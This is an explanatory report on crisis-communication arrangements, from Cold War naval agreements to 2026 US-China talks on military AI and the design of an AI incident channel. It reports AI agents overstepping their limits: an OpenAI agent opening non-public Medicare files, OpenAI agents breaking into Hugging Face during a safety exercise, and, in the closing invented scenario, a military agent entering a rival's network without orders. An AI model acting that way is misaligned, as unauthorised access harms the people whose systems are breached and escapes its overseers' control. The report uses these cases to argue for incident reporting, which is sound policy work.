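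When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the sea around the island and cancelled several military dialogues, including the yearly maritime talks. China did not formally suspend the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh say the cancellations made it effectively unusable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defense secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The link was also slow, because a caller had to give 48 hours' notice.

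In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Pentagon officials reported fewer after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November and agreed to reopen military contacts. These counts come only from the Pentagon, which also decided which intercepts were risky. But the rules for aircraft stayed the same while the number rose and fell, which suggests that orders from above mattered more than the rules. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was soon to lead American forces in the Pacific, believed Chinese crews were following instructions to create tense situations so that the Americans would leave.

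The Naval Institute article offers two more explanations. The first is that both governments now release videos of bad flying, and Chinese admirals are unlikely to admit a fault that the public has seen. The second is that the US navy secretary and the Soviet admiral signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their heads of government, while the Chinese accords bind only the defence ministries. The article favours a summit to produce a full agreement between the governments. That might help, though the hotline linked the leaders themselves and still went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

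### Why Beijing distrusts crisis safeguards

Chinese officials have a serious argument against rules and hotlines for military encounters. Most dangerous encounters happen near China, where American ships and aircraft come to gather intelligence or assert navigation rights. If these arrangements make the visits safer, the United States can make more of them. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why the incidents all took place close to China, and said the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, had complained that March that by "guardrails" the United States really meant that China should not respond when attacked.

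China and the United States also disagree about the law of the sea. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has economic rights up to 200 miles from its shore. China and several other countries believe these rights also let them object to foreign military activity there, while the United States regards the same waters as open to all navies. Beijing may therefore see agreeing to rules for polite encounters as consenting to the presence of foreign forces in these waters.

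Washington replies that its operations are lawful and will continue with or without safeguards, so China's refusal only makes deaths more likely. Events after the 2001 collision support the claim that operations would continue, since American surveillance flights near China resumed about five weeks later. If even a collision hardly interrupts the flights, safer rules cannot do much to increase them. The Soviet case gives Washington's argument less support, because American operations near the Soviet Union became bolder in the 1980s, while the 1972 agreement was in force. The main cause was a change in strategy, but a navy that trusts the rules may find a bold strategy easier to adopt.

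The strongest reason for China to change its mind may be the growing reach of its own navy. Soviet warships sailed all over the world, so the rules protected them near American coasts as well. Until recently, Chinese ships mostly stayed near home. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) cites predictions that China's navy will be able to operate globally within a decade. As its ships follow more foreign exercises and pass more foreign coasts, China stands to gain more from rules that protect visiting ships.

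Some Americans oppose an agreement too. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, the naval lawyer Raul Pedrozo argues that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget. He also points out that coastguard ships, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships do most of the harassing, and an agreement between navies would not cover them. The fishing boats are still a problem, though his view that the Chinese navy was too local to deserve equal treatment is now outdated.

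Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, written after a Chinese warship nearly hit the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea in 2018, argues that safety rules will not prevent such encounters without a political compromise. McKinney suggests a compromise like the one reached in 1989. China would openly accept certain rights, and the United States would quietly stop demonstrating them. Such a compromise is harder to imagine in the South China Sea, where other countries also have claims.

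### Russia and the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of European confidence-building measures that grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, and governments last updated it in 2011. Members tell one another each year what forces they have, give notice of large exercises and accept some inspections. Any member that sees unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

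Ukraine used the Vienna Document in February 2022 to ask Russia why its troops were gathering on Ukraine's borders. Russia did not explain, and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then requested. Russia invaded days later. In 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the document.

The procedure could not have stopped a government that had decided to attack, but it may still have been worth having. War on the Rocks argues that a rival's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as early warning, and a state that is only holding an exercise has little reason not to say so. However, Griffiths (2000), in *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East*, cites the Canadian scholar James Macintosh's point that more information about a dangerous neighbour's forces can make relations worse if it feeds existing fears.

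### What lasted, and what software changes

Chai attributes the success of the 1972 agreement to both navies' interest in preserving their ships, to simple rules, and to professional sailors who prepared carefully, spoke the same technical language and stayed out of the news. He adds that each side could check what the other had done. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, similarly conclude from the maritime talks with China that dialogues last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

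Regular, narrow talks are not enough. The maritime talks with China were both, yet they stopped for more than two years before resuming in April 2024. The two sides did not share an interest in avoiding clashes. Soviet admirals worried that their own captains might start a clash, whereas the Chinese government sometimes seems to find the risk useful because it may keep the Americans away. There are too few agreements to separate the effect of this difference from the effects of publicity or the dispute over Taiwan. But a shared fear of clashes seems to be the condition that the others depend on, since a government that has it will want to answer when the other side calls.

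Accidents with military AI could well inspire such a fear, but the checking is harder to reproduce. A captain on the bridge can see and photograph how close the other ship is and where its guns point, but he cannot see a drone's software. Two drones that look identical may run different programs, and an update can change how a drone behaves overnight. If one swerves towards a ship, both sides can agree that it swerved and still have no shared evidence of the cause. That evidence is in records that only the drone's owner holds, and sharing them might reveal how the drone works.

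Autonomous drones also change who can be held responsible. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot, which showed that the navy had not ordered the flight. With an autonomous drone there may be no pilot to blame, and a rival cannot easily check a promise to correct the program. But a correction can reach every drone of that type at once, while reprimanding a pilot did not correct all the others.

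The old agreements also depended on having time to respond. A complaint about a near miss could go through an attaché because the incident was already over and the aim was to prevent the next one. A fault that spreads through computer networks may still be doing damage while officials arrange the call. Anthony and colleagues point out that the designers of the 1972 agreement had piloted ships and aircraft in mind, and that cyber intrusion into warships was not a danger then. The 1989 ban on interfering with command networks comes closest to covering such intrusion, but a victim would first have to detect it and work out who was responsible.

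More of the old approach still works where software controls something that people can see. Pilots can reasonably be asked to use "caution and prudence", but a program needs numbers, so the fixed distances that the US Navy rejected in 1972 might suit drones better than they suited captains. Moss notes that radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, so a ship's crew could tell whether a drone had come too close without knowing anything about its code.

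## What have the United States, China and Russia agreed on military AI?

The three powers have put much less in writing about military AI than the American and Soviet navies did about ships in 1972. The firmest commitment is one sentence on nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese governments both published in November 2024. A broader promise to involve humans in military decisions dates from November 2026, but the public evidence for it is a television interview with one American official. Russia is not party to either commitment.

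### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Before Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons, such as drones, and from the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's official summary of the meeting contained such a pledge. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the governments. The Chinese foreign ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among several areas of cooperation. Both governments also announced that their armed forces would resume contact, but they treated this as a separate matter, and officials seem to have kept AI and military talks apart since.

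The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

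Twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, had pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had each promised to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. He invited China and Russia to say the same. China did so that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry published both points in almost the same words.

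The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use a weapon, not the software that detects an attack, assesses it or advises the leader who has to respond. The Soviet warning system that gave a false alarm in 1983 would have complied with it, since people would still have made the final choice. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so the promise probably didn't require either to change its plans. Its main use is that a later leader who did want this would have to break a public commitment. The sentence on prudence contains nothing that anyone could check.

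Biden left office two months later. The two countries did little more together on AI until the spring of 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, which attributes this to China's determination to catch up with the United States.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published two days later, said the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that here covers trade and diplomacy as well as nuclear weapons. Neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

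The public learned about the plan for AI talks from officials' remarks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as CFR's *Trump wraps China visit* reports. When a reporter asked about it on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention non-state actors or weapons.

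Before the summit, analysts had said that Trump and Xi shared fears of autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. Bessent's protocol dealt with what terrorists or criminals might do with AI, the kind of danger that is easiest for rivals to discuss because neither government has to say anything about its own forces.

The choice of negotiators also shaped the talks. Diplomats and science officials organised the Geneva meeting, but under the new arrangement the two countries' trade teams coordinated AI matters, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Trade negotiators meet often, so this channel is fairly stable. According to the analysis, they would probably favour subjects close to trade, such as export controls. Their usual work has little to do with military accidents.

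After Reuters reported in July that the talks would take place in September, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). China had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. The commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the talks, and it tightened them in November.

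### Two versions of the September agreement

The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry confirmed this on 24 September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. By then Xi was in Washington on a state visit. The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

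| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the two sides did | "established" the dialogue | agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new communication channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

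"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for artificial intelligence in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese passage, however, uses "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble once officials have to write down which incidents to report. The software in an air-defence battery is AI by many definitions, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might think that only the most advanced models counted.

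Neither passage mentions weapons or armed forces. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, so a malfunctioning drone might or might not qualify.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China dealt with military matters in a separate part of their agreement. They promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their forces, aiming to finish a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

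Both governments also made clear that their agreement was limited. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. When a reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, he said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials had taken the same position in Geneva.

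### The soldiers' talks

The defence working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They discussed further channels for managing crises and ways to share information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relies on the South China Morning Post.

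Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called this the group's fourth meeting. That count is probably right, because the Pentagon had announced a first meeting of a crisis communications group with China in October 2020. UA.News calls the November meeting the group's first, but also describes it as the first since the September summit, which may explain the confusion.

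The two navies then held their yearly talks on safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, after a preparatory meeting in Hawaii in May. The officers reviewed how well both sides had followed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. In August, Admiral Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, had met the Chinese general responsible for the area around Taiwan, their first meeting in person for two years.

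None of these accounts mentions AI. Officers may have raised it in private, and a memorandum on crisis communication could help after an AI accident even if it never mentioned AI. But in the public record, the military talks deal with crises and leave out AI, which trade officials discuss without military officers present. Neither set of talks covers an accident involving a military AI system.

### Bessent's speech in New York

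On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to use the AI dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command". They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about how far the two countries differed.

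An exchange on testing would be new between these governments, and testing is one of the areas in which a government can give away useful knowledge by helping another. However, Bessent was talking about models that companies release, and armed forces do not release their weapons. Some of the methods would still apply, since militaries also use commercial models. Checking how a radar behaves under jamming, or whether a drone can be recalled, would require different tests and experts.

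It is unclear whether China had accepted this agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human judgement. Russian state media gave foreign audiences a similar account of the speech. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) repeats Bessent's hopes for the exchange and includes no comment from Moscow.

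### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

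These are three different promises. Suppose a commander orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The third version allows this because a human launched the operation. The first seems to forbid it because no human is involved when a drone picks a target. Under the second, it depends on whether one drone strike counts as a "major" action. All three also refer to human involvement or to AI not being autonomous, whereas the Lima statement referred to human control. Involvement can fall well short of control, as when a person approves a list of targets without reading it.

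Neither government appears to have published any of the three. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the commitment. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes this line next to Bessent's. Xi's words could cover weapons, but they could equally refer to chatbots or power grids. Xinhua also presented them as Xi's own remark, which is weaker than an agreement between both leaders.

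Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific military promise, or the leaders may have discussed weapons and the Chinese government preferred not to say so. The American and Chinese accounts had already differed in May, when the White House announced that both leaders opposed tolls in the Strait of Hormuz and an Iranian nuclear weapon. China's readout mentioned neither, as Bonnie Glaser notes in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026).

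China is willing to put its position on military AI in writing. In the week after the summit, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules for military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The statement also backs a role for the UN, which fits China's general position better than a private understanding with Washington does.

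An unpublished promise is also hard to carry out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Officials would have to decide which operations count as major and what a human must do in them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war, and should work on them before a disaster.

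### Chip controls in the same week

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover data centres in other countries that Chinese organisations can rent computing power from. Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get under licence. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

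He saw no conflict between this and the promise on military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Two countries can indeed race to build better systems and still both want a human to authorise an attack. But the Chinese delegation in Geneva had already treated American restrictions as part of the subject, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has said that each round of sanctions made even the unofficial meetings harder.

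As far as outsiders could see, the restrictions did not stop any talks this time. The presidents met as planned and were publicly warm towards each other (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the naval talks in Shanghai went ahead the same week. In August 2022, by contrast, China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than chips do, so the difference is only weak evidence that the contacts have become harder to disrupt.

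### Did the AI dialogue meet in November?

According to both September texts, another exchange was due by the end of November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. The most specific report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, said the two sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November and were still working out the agenda, participants and topics.

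No account of what happened that day seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting, and one newspaper's report of the date isn't enough to tell which.

UDN is clearer about who runs the dialogue. It names Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, as chairs of the September session, and describes the preparations for November as part of the trade consultations. It mentions no military officers at either meeting. Some could have attended without publicity, but nothing suggests that the two defence ministries have a formal role.

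### Russia and the three-way declaration

On the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, both also met Vladimir Putin. It was the first time the leaders of the three countries had met as a group. They agreed on a four-point "Heads of State Declaration toward Peace", which Glaser describes as short on specifics. In it, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, supported higher oil output, and insisted that state officials have immunity from the International Criminal Court. They also pledged to seek UN reforms, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

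The summaries by Glaser, The Straits Times and Global Times do not mention AI, and neither do the remarks they quote from the three leaders. AI is most likely to come up in the nuclear dialogue. Glaser suggests that the three countries could use the dialogue to discuss crisis communication, nuclear doctrine and the dangers of new technologies, which would naturally include AI in early warning. China may find this easier to accept than talks on arms reductions, which it has long resisted because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two. But the declaration sets no timetable and names no delegations, so the dialogue may never begin.

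At the summit, Xi also called for the three countries to set up ways to prevent crises and communicate during them. A crisis line that included Russia would be useful for AI accidents, since September's AI incident channel is only for the United States and China.

Russia holds that existing international law already covers military AI. Its diplomats accept that humans should stay in control of weapons but say that each state should decide how. They want to keep the subject in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which works by consensus, so that Russia can block a result it dislikes. In December 2024 Russia was one of only two countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. It also does not appear to have answered Dean's invitation to promise human control of nuclear decisions.

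Russian and Chinese officials met in Beijing in early 2024 to discuss the military use of AI, and the Russian foreign ministry said afterwards that their approaches were close. No comparable talks between Russia and the United States are publicly known. This is a large gap, because those two countries own most of the world's nuclear weapons and Russian and NATO aircraft regularly meet at close range.

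### Symbolism or useful habit?

Sceptics can point out that three years of summits have produced one published sentence limiting military AI, and that it forbids something neither government is known to have planned. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded that the May summit had brought few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI, a London think tank, told The Straits Times that Putin had gained credibility from the three-way meeting and Trump "a photo opportunity he didn't need".

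Others think the contacts matter more than the texts. Analysts quoted by CBS News conceded that the September summit had brought no breakthrough, but valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating. Glaser makes a similar case for the meeting with Putin, which she calls "not nothing". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written in May for Stanford University's DigiChina, is more guarded and calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

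The AI talks show no sign yet of the steady routine that made the Cold War naval talks useful. US and Chinese officials met in May 2024 and again 28 months later, in September 2026, with different leaders and a different purpose. China's commerce ministry called the second meeting the "first dialogue" under the trade consultations. If the November session took place, it would be the first time the same teams had met on AI twice. Even so, the people who attend have probably learned something about how the other side thinks.

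The military contacts are more regular. The navies met twice in 2026 under a 1998 agreement, and the crisis working group has met four times by China's count. Their members are also the people who would have to respond if a drone behaved unexpectedly. The argument for contact is therefore stronger for these groups than for the AI dialogue, even though AI is not on their public agenda. Adding it would take less effort than creating a new forum, and Imbrie and Kania recommended this sort of step in 2019. Its success would still depend on both governments wanting to avoid a clash, and the earlier maritime talks with China could not ensure that they did.

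Placing the AI dialogue in the trade talks has helped it so far, because both leaders want those talks to continue, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. At the start of December, after the United States warned companies about new Chinese regulations, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of smearing China's business climate, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If they failed to extend the truce, Bessent and He would probably have little time for AI, and perhaps little reason to meet at all.

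## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

An AI incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to tell another about a serious event involving AI. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) made an early case for one, modeled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Trump and Xi promised to set one up in September 2026, but left most of the design open. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the real questions were whether the governments would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

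Godek and Elmgren propose a standing US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID), which would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for incident notices and review incidents afterwards. Elmgren and Koh describe a narrower channel, mainly for urgent notices. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents, one of the ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). More generally, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy think Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency, as they write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

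### What counts as an incident?

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings also expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

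Military incidents need a broader definition too. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might enter a rival's military network and only read files. This endangers nobody directly, so it would probably not count as an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition or Chan's. But it could help start a war if the rival took it for the beginning of an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be likely to trigger a notice. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggests that a better test for armed forces is whether the other side could mistake the system's actions for an attack.

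A low reporting threshold would produce many messages, and staff might miss an urgent one. The channel could avoid this by keeping urgent and routine messages apart. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, drawing on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for companies that build advanced AI. The forum's categories are information sharing, which is continuous and informal; incident reporting, which is formal notice of a specific event; and incident response. Routine exchanges would also give the staff practice, as notices of missile tests do at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

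The governments also have to decide which country must report an incident. Bessent said in November that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the news agency Report. But armed forces can run models that foreign companies have published. If a Chinese unit lost control of an agent built on an American model, only the Chinese government would be able to stop it or explain it. The country that runs the system should therefore be the one to report the incident.

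### Who reports, and how soon?

A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows about. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this twelve weeks later, on 10 September. These dates do not show how long OpenAI took to notice.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A victim may therefore know about an incident before the AI's owner does. If each side could report only incidents caused by its own AI, the channel could not have carried a report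 of this attack before the 20th, so it should also let a victim ask whether an intruder belongs to the other side.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

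Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, find large gaps in both countries. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states do. The main federal body that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it spreads oversight across several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

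European deadlines for reporting AI incidents are too long for a military crisis. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

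Armed forces can move faster without new laws, because a defence minister can order units to report and contracts can require suppliers to do the same. The deadline should run from the moment somebody suspects that a system has gone wrong, because a notice sent only after engineers understood the cause might arrive days too late. Elmgren and Koh want reporting between the governments to be voluntary, which is realistic because neither government could force the other to comply.

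### Which office answers at night?

Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so an incident during one side's working day usually happens during the other's night. Each side needs staff on duty around the clock who can read the other's language and understand a technical message.

The main disagreement is over whether these people should be civilians or officers:

| | AIRID | Notification channel | Military hotline |
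|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Jiang |
| Main purpose | Regular talks, including notices and reviews | Urgent technical notices, with routine exchanges | Explaining unusual AI operations before the rival treats them as an attack |
| Who runs it | Appointed representatives, with military and civilian subgroups | Civilian agencies | The armed forces |

Elmgren and Koh prefer that civilians run the channel because political disputes are especially likely to interrupt military contacts. They suggest that the State Department, whose Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already operates around the clock, run the American side. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models, would help. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator.

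This arrangement suits an accident at a company, but after a military accident, the defenders who have to judge the message are military personnel, and civilian staff would have to find them first. Jiang's hotline would avoid that delay but might not survive a political quarrel. AIRID comes closest to combining the two approaches, since its military and civilian subgroups would both include technical staff and cybersecurity experts. It is modeled on the 1998 maritime agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries have met twice a year since 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

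The duty officer who receives a message may not be allowed to reply. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", according to The Straits Times. The two governments could agree in advance to let the duty officer confirm receipt, pass the message on and ask factual questions, none of which would commit the leaders to anything. Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident involving nuclear command and control, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

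### What would the first message contain?

Reports under the European code should cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and the root cause. Nobody will know most of this in the first hours. A first message could give only the kind of system involved, where and when it acted, whether it has stopped, what the sender does not yet know, and when the next message will come. Jiang's hotline would let a government describe an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because a government that claims certainty too early may have to correct itself and look as if it had lied.

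A fixed form with numbered fields would reduce the risk of mistranslation. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing schemes for describing AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The recipient has to be sure that a message comes from the other government, since a hacker or a third country could send a fake one. A voice on the telephone is poor proof now that AI can imitate voices. Written messages over dedicated, encrypted terminals are safer, especially if officials exchange the codes in person and the terminals do not depend on networks that an incident might affect. Operators of the US–Soviet hotline sent test messages every hour. Kelly and colleagues' institute also has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient communications system for preventing or containing conflict.

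### Keeping secrets and reviewing incidents

Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and keep out intelligence and arguments over blame. A military can say when its AI agent entered a network and when it stopped without explaining how the agent got in. But the victim will want to know how it got in to repair the damage. The sender could instead name the machines to check, which reveals less. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives times of tension will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

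Once the danger is over, technical staff from both sides could review the incident. They could meet within about two months, compare the records each side is willing to show, and agree on what the AI's owner will change. The two sides could then meet yearly to look for patterns, as the American and Soviet navies did. If the same kind of agent has acted outside its limits three times, the owner's earlier fixes evidently did not work. The papers would have to stay confidential, as they did at the naval meetings.

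### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose the US military uses an AI agent to look for weak points in its own supply networks. At 1 a.m. on a summer Sunday in Washington, 1 p.m. in Beijing, the agent, without orders to do so, passes through a commercial shipping company's systems into a network that the Chinese military uses to move fuel. The Chinese navy is holding an exercise near Taiwan, and an American aircraft carrier is sailing towards it. The roles could just as easily be reversed.

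| Hour | What the Americans know | What the Chinese know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Someone is reading records of fuel deliveries |
| 3 | The agent has left its permitted area. An officer shuts it down without knowing whose network it entered | The intruder has gone quiet |
| 5 | The network belongs to the Chinese military | The intruder came through a server in the United States |
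| 6 | The agent may have left something behind | The Americans have admitted the intrusion and called it an accident |
| 12 | The agent misread a rule about where it could go | The times in the American message match their own records |

At hour 6 the Americans fill in the agreed form. They write that around hour 0 an AI system belonging to their armed forces entered a Chinese military logistics network without orders, and that they shut it down at hour 3. They say they have found no changes to the network but are still checking, do not yet know the cause, and will write again at hour 12. They leave out the agent's methods.

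The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt within minutes and passes the message to the network's defenders, who see that the intruder did stop at hour 3. This gives commanders a reason to search the network and wait for the second message before they act, though it doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident. A day later Beijing protests angrily and demands a review.

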